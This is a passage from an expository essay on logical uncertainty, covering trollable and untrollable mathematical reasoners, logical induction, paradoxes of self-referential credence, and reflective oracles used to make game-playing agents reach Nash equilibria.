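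Defenders of Solomonoff's prior answer a similar objection by pointing out that data accumulates. This answer works for digits of pi and other questions that PA settles, since every logical inductor ends up with the same prices for them. It doesn't work for "PA is consistent", because PA never settles that sentence. A limiting price of 90 cents for it is therefore no evidence that PA is consistent. The price is useful mainly because it lets the reasoner still adopt either the sentence or its denial as a new axiom and adjust its other prices accordingly.

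### Steering a reasoner with true theorems

Logical induction doesn't use Bayes' theorem to respond to proofs. An approach that may seem simpler is to give every sentence a computable prior credence and update by Bayes' theorem whenever a theorem arrives. In 2016 Abram Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that someone who chooses which theorems to reveal can push such a reasoner's credences up and down forever without telling it anything false.

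The simplest version of the result, due mainly to Garrabrant, assumes that a program calculates the credences exactly, that they satisfy the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and that no theorem has credence 0. Let A be any sentence with a credence strictly between 0 and 1.

1. There is a theorem T to which the reasoner gives a credence of at most ½ on the assumption that A is true. Otherwise every theorem would get more than ½ on that assumption, and every refutable sentence less than ½. A program could then use these credences to give a correct verdict on everything PA settles, and we have seen that no program can do that.
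2. Show the reasoner "if A, then T". This is a theorem because T is.
3. The reasoner has to rule out every case in which A is true and T is false, which is at least half of its credence in A. The cases in which A is false are unaffected. The odds of A therefore fall by at least half.
4. Repeat this to push A as low as you like. To push it up, do the same with the denial of A in place of A.

Suppose the reasoner treats A and T as independent and gives them credences of 50% and 40%. It then gives 20% to both being true and 30% to A being true without T. After it sees "if A, then T", it rules out the 30%, and its credence in A drops to 20/70, or about 29%. If it had seen T instead, it would also have ruled out the cases in which both are false, and its credence in A would have stayed at 50%. The person steering the reasoner has lowered its credence in A by showing it a true statement and withholding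 T.

Something similar can happen to people. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice implies that we can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns this may become less confident in the axiom, and a teacher who mentions only its strange consequences could lower their confidence much further.

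Demski had hoped to avoid the problem with a reasoner that updates on "T is provable" instead of on T, and is certain in advance that whatever is provable is true. The main theorem shows that this reasoner can be steered too, for a wide range of sentences. PA will eventually prove or disprove some of these sentences, so the reasoner may be confidently wrong about them until it finds or is shown the proof. This can happen without a hostile teacher, since a reasoner that searches for its own proofs might happen to find them in a misleading order.

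### Taking account of how the theorems arrive

One response to Demski's result was that the reasoner ignores where its information comes from. If someone shows you ten red balls from a pit, what you should conclude about the rest depends on whether they picked the balls at random or looked for red ones.

The prior in Sam Eisenstat's construction, described in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, assumes that a random process draws sentences one at a time and announces each one unless it contradicts the earlier announcements by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". When T is the seventh theorem proved, the reasoner updates on "the seventh announcement is T", which is more informative than "T is true".

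Its credence in A is then the probability that A will appear in a later announcement. Suppose each draw has a 1% chance of producing A and a 1% chance of producing its denial. As long as the announcements so far contradict neither, A and its denial each have at least a 1% chance of coming next. The credence in A therefore stays between 1% and 99%, whatever theorems anyone chooses to reveal.

The credences converge because any finite set of sentences can be labeled true or false in only finitely many ways, so after some point the theorems rule out no more labelings. If the set includes all the likely draws, later theorems can affect the credence in A only through unlikely draws, whose influence we can make as small as we like by starting with a larger set. The limit depends on which theorems eventually arrive but not on their order.

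The protection is weak for most sentences. The chances of drawing different sentences can't add up to more than 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a 1% chance each. For the rest, the guarantee allows credences below 1% or above 99%, and a hostile teacher may be able to cause very large swings before the credences settle. Eisenstat's reasoner also wrongly assumes that such a teacher makes announcements at random. The teacher still can't steer it forever, because its prior limits how much any selection of theorems can move it.

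A comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* notes that logical induction is also immune, though it isn't exactly a Bayesian probability distribution. Its prices converge for any computable order of theorems, even if the program that chooses the next theorem checks the prices first. If that program could make a price rise and fall forever, a trader could keep buying at the low points and selling at the high ones.

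## A sentence about the reasoner's own credence

Someone who wants to steer a reasoner can check its credences before choosing which theorem to reveal. The truth of a sentence can also depend directly on those credences. Let H be the sentence "the reasoner's credence in H is below ½".

To write H exactly, we add a symbol to the language of PA for the reasoner's credence in the sentence with a given code number. The method behind Gödel's sentence then gives us an H for which PA proves "H if and only if the credence in H is below ½". Campbell-Moore argues in *Self-Referential Probability* (2016) against banning such sentences. Any language that can express arithmetic and general laws about credences, such as "every tautology has credence 1", contains sentences like H.

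People can face much the same problem. *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen, 2021) discusses Hilary Greaves's example of Alice, whose insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence. Alice can't hide how confident she is. If her chance of promotion is 1 − x when her credence that she'll be promoted is x, she can settle on ½, which matches the chance. But if she will be promoted if and only if that credence is below ½, no credence seems right.

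### Every credence undermines itself

Suppose the reasoner accepts PA, is coherent, and is always certain what its own credences are.

1. If its credence in H is below ½, say 30%, it is certain of that. But PA proves that this is equivalent to H, so its credence in H must be 1.
2. If its credence in H is ½ or more, it is certain that the credence isn't below ½. So its credence in H must be 0.

Coherence allowed any credence in "Z never halts", but here it allows none. Learning more arithmetic doesn't help, because the same two steps apply even to a reasoner who is certain of every truth about whole numbers. The earlier argument, about the program R that looked up the credence that it would halt and did the opposite, ruled out only computable credences. This one applies to uncomputable credences too.

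Even imperfect self-knowledge can make the reasoner's credences incoherent. Suppose it is more than 50% confident of the truth about whether its credence in H is below ½. If that credence were below ½, H would be true and the reasoner would be more than 50% confident of it, which is a contradiction. So the credence is ½ or more, and H is false. But then the reasoner is also more than 50% confident of H's denial, and the two credences add up to more than 1.

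A coherent reasoner must therefore be badly informed about its own credence in H. For example, it can have a credence of 30% in H only if it gives 70% to the false claim that its credence in H is at least ½.

Andy Egan and Adam Elga suggested in 2005 that someone like Alice should refuse to believe the description of her own situation. That might work for Alice, who could doubt what she has heard about her boss, but it doesn't work for H, because anyone who accepts PA has to accept the equivalence.

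### Caie's argument for incoherence

Michael Caie argued in 2013 that the reasoner should give up coherence instead, because it would be odd if rationality sometimes required people to have poor access to their own beliefs. He also argued from accuracy, using the same score as for the digits of pi, which adds up the squared gaps between credences and the truth. Here, though, the reasoner's choice of credences affects whether the sentence is true.

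| Credence in H | Credence in its denial | Is H true? | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | yes | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no | 0.5 |
| 0.49 | 0 | yes | 0.2601 |
| 0.5 | 1 | no | 0.25 |

The last row has the best possible score. If the credence in H is below ½, H is true and the gap is more than ½. If the credence is ½ or more, H is false and the gap is at least ½. The score therefore can't be lower than 0.25, and the only credences that achieve this are ½ in H and 1 in its denial, which add up to 1.5.

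This seems to conflict with the theorem that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones closer to the truth in every possible situation. Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 score better than 0.5 and 1 whether H is true (1.125 against 1.25) or false (0.125 against 0.25). But a reasoner that switched to 0.25 and 0.75 would make H true, so its score would worsen from 0.25 to 1.125. Caie thinks only the score the reasoner would actually get should count.

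### Should beliefs aim at their own effects?

Another of Greaves's examples makes Caie's rule look less attractive. Emily can see a child in front of her, and ten more children, who can read her mind, are waiting in a summerhouse. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out with chance 1 − x/2. If Emily is certain that the child in front of her is there, each of the others has an even chance of coming out. Her best credence for each is then ½, which gives an expected score of 10 × 0.25, or 2.5. If she becomes certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can be certain of that too. Her score then improves to 1, all of it from her mistake about the child in front of her, so a rule that counts the effects of her beliefs requires her to deny what she can see.

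Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein reply that we should separate the act of adopting a belief from the belief itself. We can judge the act by its effects, but we should judge the belief by how well it fits the world.

Campbell-Moore shows that Caie's rule has other strange consequences. It can require different credences in logically equivalent sentences, and what it recommends can depend on how we measure accuracy. It can even recommend negative credences if we don't rule them out in advance. Take the sentence "my credence in this sentence is above −0.1 and below 0.5". If the credence is in that range, the sentence is true and the gap is more than 0.5. If the credence is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false and the gap is at least 0.5. But at −0.1 the sentence is false and the gap is only 0.1, so the rule recommends a credence of −0.1.

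Campbell-Moore suggests judging possible credences by how accurate they look from the reasoner's present point of view, without counting the effect of adopting them. This removes Caie's accuracy argument for incoherence, but the conflict with self-knowledge remains. Bets don't resolve it either. Suppose the reasoner buys and sells tickets that pay $1 if H is true, at a price equal to its credence in H. Anyone who knows the price can win at least 50 cents from it. If the price is below 50 cents, H is true and they buy a ticket. Otherwise, H is false and they sell one. Campbell-Moore concludes that people shouldn't bet at their credences in this case.

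Campbell-Moore handles self-knowledge by adapting Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which sentences such as "this sentence is not true" are neither true nor false. The reasoner has to be certain of a statement about its credences only if the statement is true in Kripke's sense. H is neither true nor false, so the requirement doesn't apply, and the reasoner's attitude to H is the whole interval from 0 to 1 instead of a single number. This gives up part of ordinary probability theory, since in one version even "H or not H" doesn't get a credence of 1.

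Bowen also recommends representing suspended judgement with a set of credences, but keeps ordinary logic. A new sentence, "not every credence in my set for this sentence is ½ or more", then causes trouble. Someone whose set runs from 0 to 1 can see that the sentence is true and should become certain of it. But then the only credence in the set is 1, and the sentence is false. Bowen answers that it should be indeterminate which set the person has. We can then write another sentence about that indeterminacy, and Bowen gives the same kind of answer one level up, and so on without end.

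### Knowing a credence almost exactly

A reasoner can keep ordinary logic and the probability axioms if it is very slightly unsure of its own credences, as Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013. Under their rule, if the reasoner's credence in a sentence lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does. Since a and b can be as close to the credence as we like, the reasoner knows its credence to any number of decimal places.

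1. Suppose the credence in H is 0.3. It lies strictly between 0.2 and 0.4, so the reasoner is certain that it is below ½. The credence in H should therefore be 1. The same argument rules out every other credence below ½.
2. Suppose it is 0.7. The reasoner is certain that it is above ½, so the credence should be 0. This rules out every credence above ½.
3. Suppose it is exactly ½. Any range with ½ strictly inside it also contains numbers just below ½. The reasoner is certain that its credence lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but it can give a 50% chance to the credence being below ½. Its credence in H is then ½, as we supposed.

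H is false in this case, because ½ isn't below ½, but the reasoner never finds out. For each n, it is certain that its credence in H is within 1/n of ½. Yet it assigns a 50% chance that this credence is below ½, which could happen only if the difference were smaller than every ordinary fraction. This is like the doubt about Z, where the reasoner was certain that Z hadn't halted after any ordinary number of steps but still allowed that it might halt. Gaifman's condition would remove the doubt about H and bring back the contradiction.

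MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. A consistent language can contain a symbol that describes a reasoner's credences in all the language's sentences, to within any margin of error, even though it can't contain one that picks out exactly its own true sentences. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, so it shows that suitable credences exist but doesn't give a way to calculate them. No program could, because they are coherent with PA.

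### A price that stays near the threshold

We can also let the reasoner keep revising its credence. Campbell-Moore, extending an idea of Hannes Leitgeb's, considers a process in which the credence at each stage is the proportion of earlier stages at which the sentence was true. If the credence in H starts at 0, H is true, so the next credence is 1. H is then false, and the credence falls to ½. The credences that follow are ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3/7 and so on. They approach ½, while H keeps switching between true and false.

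A logical inductor behaves similarly if we give it a new sentence each day. Let Hₙ be the sentence "the price of Hₙ on day n is below 50 cents". The prices are computable, so we can prove or refute each Hₙ in PA by calculating its price on day n, and its price eventually goes to $1 or $0. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of Hₙ on day n itself approaches 50 cents as n grows.

1. Suppose the price on day n is below 49 cents for infinitely many n. On all those days Hₙ is true.
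2. A trader can buy a share on such a day, wait until the proof appears, and then buy another. It gains more than 51 cents each time and never risks more than 49 cents.
3. If the price is above 51 cents infinitely often, a trader can profit by selling shares in the same way.
4. No trader exploits the prices, so the price on day n must eventually stay between 49 and 51 cents. The same argument works for any narrower range around 50 cents.

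Even a price of 49.99 cents makes Hₙ true, so a trader that bought below 50 cents and sold otherwise would make at least 50 cents on every share. But a trader's orders must vary continuously with the price, so no trader can switch suddenly from buying to selling at 50 cents. A trader could go from buying one share at 49.99 cents to selling one at 50.01, but the reasoner could then choose a price in between at which the trader orders almost nothing.

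If the proportion of true sentences in the list H₁, H₂, H₃, … converges, its limit must be 50%. Otherwise a trader could profit by always buying or always selling shares. So for these traders, the sentences are about as hard to predict as coin tosses, although each one is either provable or refutable.

### Players who predict each other

Two reasoners can face the same difficulty without any self-referential sentence. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ.

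Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing time, and each has a copy of the other's code. If the first is going to play heads, the second can work this out and play tails. But the first can work that out too, and will switch to tails. No pair of definite choices is consistent with both players predicting correctly. If they predict by simulation, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever makes a choice. An ordinary halting oracle doesn't help, because players that use it are oracle machines, and it can only decide whether ordinary programs halt.

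Game theory solves this by letting the players choose at random. If both toss fair coins, neither can do better by changing strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the theory assumes that players can randomize, and it gives players a special status that the rest of the world lacks. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) look for a way to treat players as ordinary programs in an environment that other programs can reason about.

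Their solution is an oracle that takes questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?" M can toss coins, and it can consult the same oracle. For programs that always finish and output 0 or 1, the oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

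Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were greater than ½, the oracle would always answer yes, and the program would always output 0. If it were less than ½, the oracle would always answer no, and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability is exactly ½, and the oracle has to answer yes half the time.

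The oracle's odds of answering yes depend on the probability the program asks about. If the program asks about 30% instead, it has to output 1 exactly 30% of the time, so the oracle has to answer yes 70% of the time.

The oracle doesn't have to answer at random if the program outputs 1 when the answer is yes and 0 when it is no. Always answering yes, always answering no and tossing a fair coin are all consistent. Campbell-Moore gives a similar example, adapted from Jennifer Carr, of someone who can do a handstand if and only if their credence that they will manage it is at least ½. They will be right whether they are certain of success or certain of failure.

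Fallenstein and colleagues use another fixed-point theorem to prove that one oracle can follow the rules for every program at once. The program that does the opposite of the oracle's answer shows why random answers are needed. As the chance of a yes rises past ½, the correct answer jumps from yes to no, so without random answers the oracle's answer could never match the correct one. The third rule allows the oracle to answer at random when the chance is exactly ½.

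### Matching pennies with a reflective oracle

Each player in matching pennies now needs to ask only one question. The first player wants to match, so it asks whether the second will play heads with probability greater than ½, and plays heads if the answer is yes. The second wants to differ, so it asks whether the first will play tails with probability greater than ½, and also plays heads if the answer is yes.

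1. Suppose the second player's chance of heads is greater than ½. The oracle answers yes to the first player, who always plays heads. It therefore answers no to the second player, who always plays tails. This is a contradiction.
2. Suppose the second player's chance of heads is less than ½. Then the first player always plays tails, so the second always plays heads, which is also a contradiction.
3. The second player's chance of heads is therefore exactly ½. The second player gets a random answer only if the first player's chance of tails is also exactly ½.

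Both players therefore choose as if they were tossing fair coins. Their programs contain no coin-tossing instruction, and all the randomness comes from the oracle.

The players can predict each other correctly only if the oracle's answers are random, because a definite answer about either player's choice would lead to a choice that made the answer wrong. Each player knows the other's exact probability of playing heads, and more computing time wouldn't improve that prediction. So unlike a credence of 10% in a digit of pi, these probabilities don't express ignorance of a settled fact.

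The ½ depends on the payoffs and does not come from treating two unknown possibilities alike. Suppose the first player gets a dollar if both play heads but only a third of a dollar if both play tails, while the second still gets a dollar if they differ. The second player must then play heads with probability ¼, the only probability that makes the first player indifferent (¼ × 1 = ¾ × ⅓). At any other probability, the first player would have a definite best choice, which the second would predict and avoid matching.

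Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players of this kind always reach a Nash equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads to it. When a game has several equilibria, as when two drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, the choice of oracle determines which equilibrium the players reach.

### Learning to predict the other player

No program can calculate a reflective oracle's answers, or even the probabilities of those answers to within 0.1. If one could, an ordinary program without coin tosses could calculate the likely answer about itself and do the opposite. Its output would be certain, so the third rule wouldn't apply, and the oracle would be wrong.

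But a reflective oracle needn't be as powerful as a halting oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that a limit reasoner can approximate one, and that access to a reflective oracle isn't in general enough to solve the halting problem. Suppose a program outputs 1 if another program p halts, and otherwise runs forever. If p never halts, the program outputs neither 1 nor 0, and the rules let the oracle answer either way, so a yes doesn't show that p halts.

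In matching pennies, the players knew each other's programs. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, consider players who have to learn each other's strategies during a game that never ends. A player who updates by Bayes' theorem can learn to predict an opponent if it gave the opponent's actual strategy positive probability at the start, a condition Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called a "grain of truth" in 1993. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who are unsure which strategy in the class they face.

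This is easy for some small classes of strategies. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain in the short run by defecting. Suppose each expects the other to cooperate until some unknown date, or until somebody defects, and then to defect forever. The best reply is a strategy of the same type, which may stop cooperating just before the other player is likely to. The class of all ordinary programs has the problem that Putnam found in prediction, because a player who took every computable strategy seriously would have to do something that no program can do.

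Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to reasonable beliefs about the class. If the players know the rules of a repeated game, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. This is surprising for matching pennies, because a player maximising its expected winnings never has a reason to prefer a random choice to a definite one. The oracle supplies the randomness when the player is indifferent.

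The result also extends to players who don't know the rules of the game, as long as the game is computable. These players use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its credences, and acts for a while as if it were true. For any margin of error, the probability that each player's strategy is within that margin of the best reply approaches 1. Limit reasoners can approximate all these strategies as closely as we like, although they can't tell at any given time how close they are.
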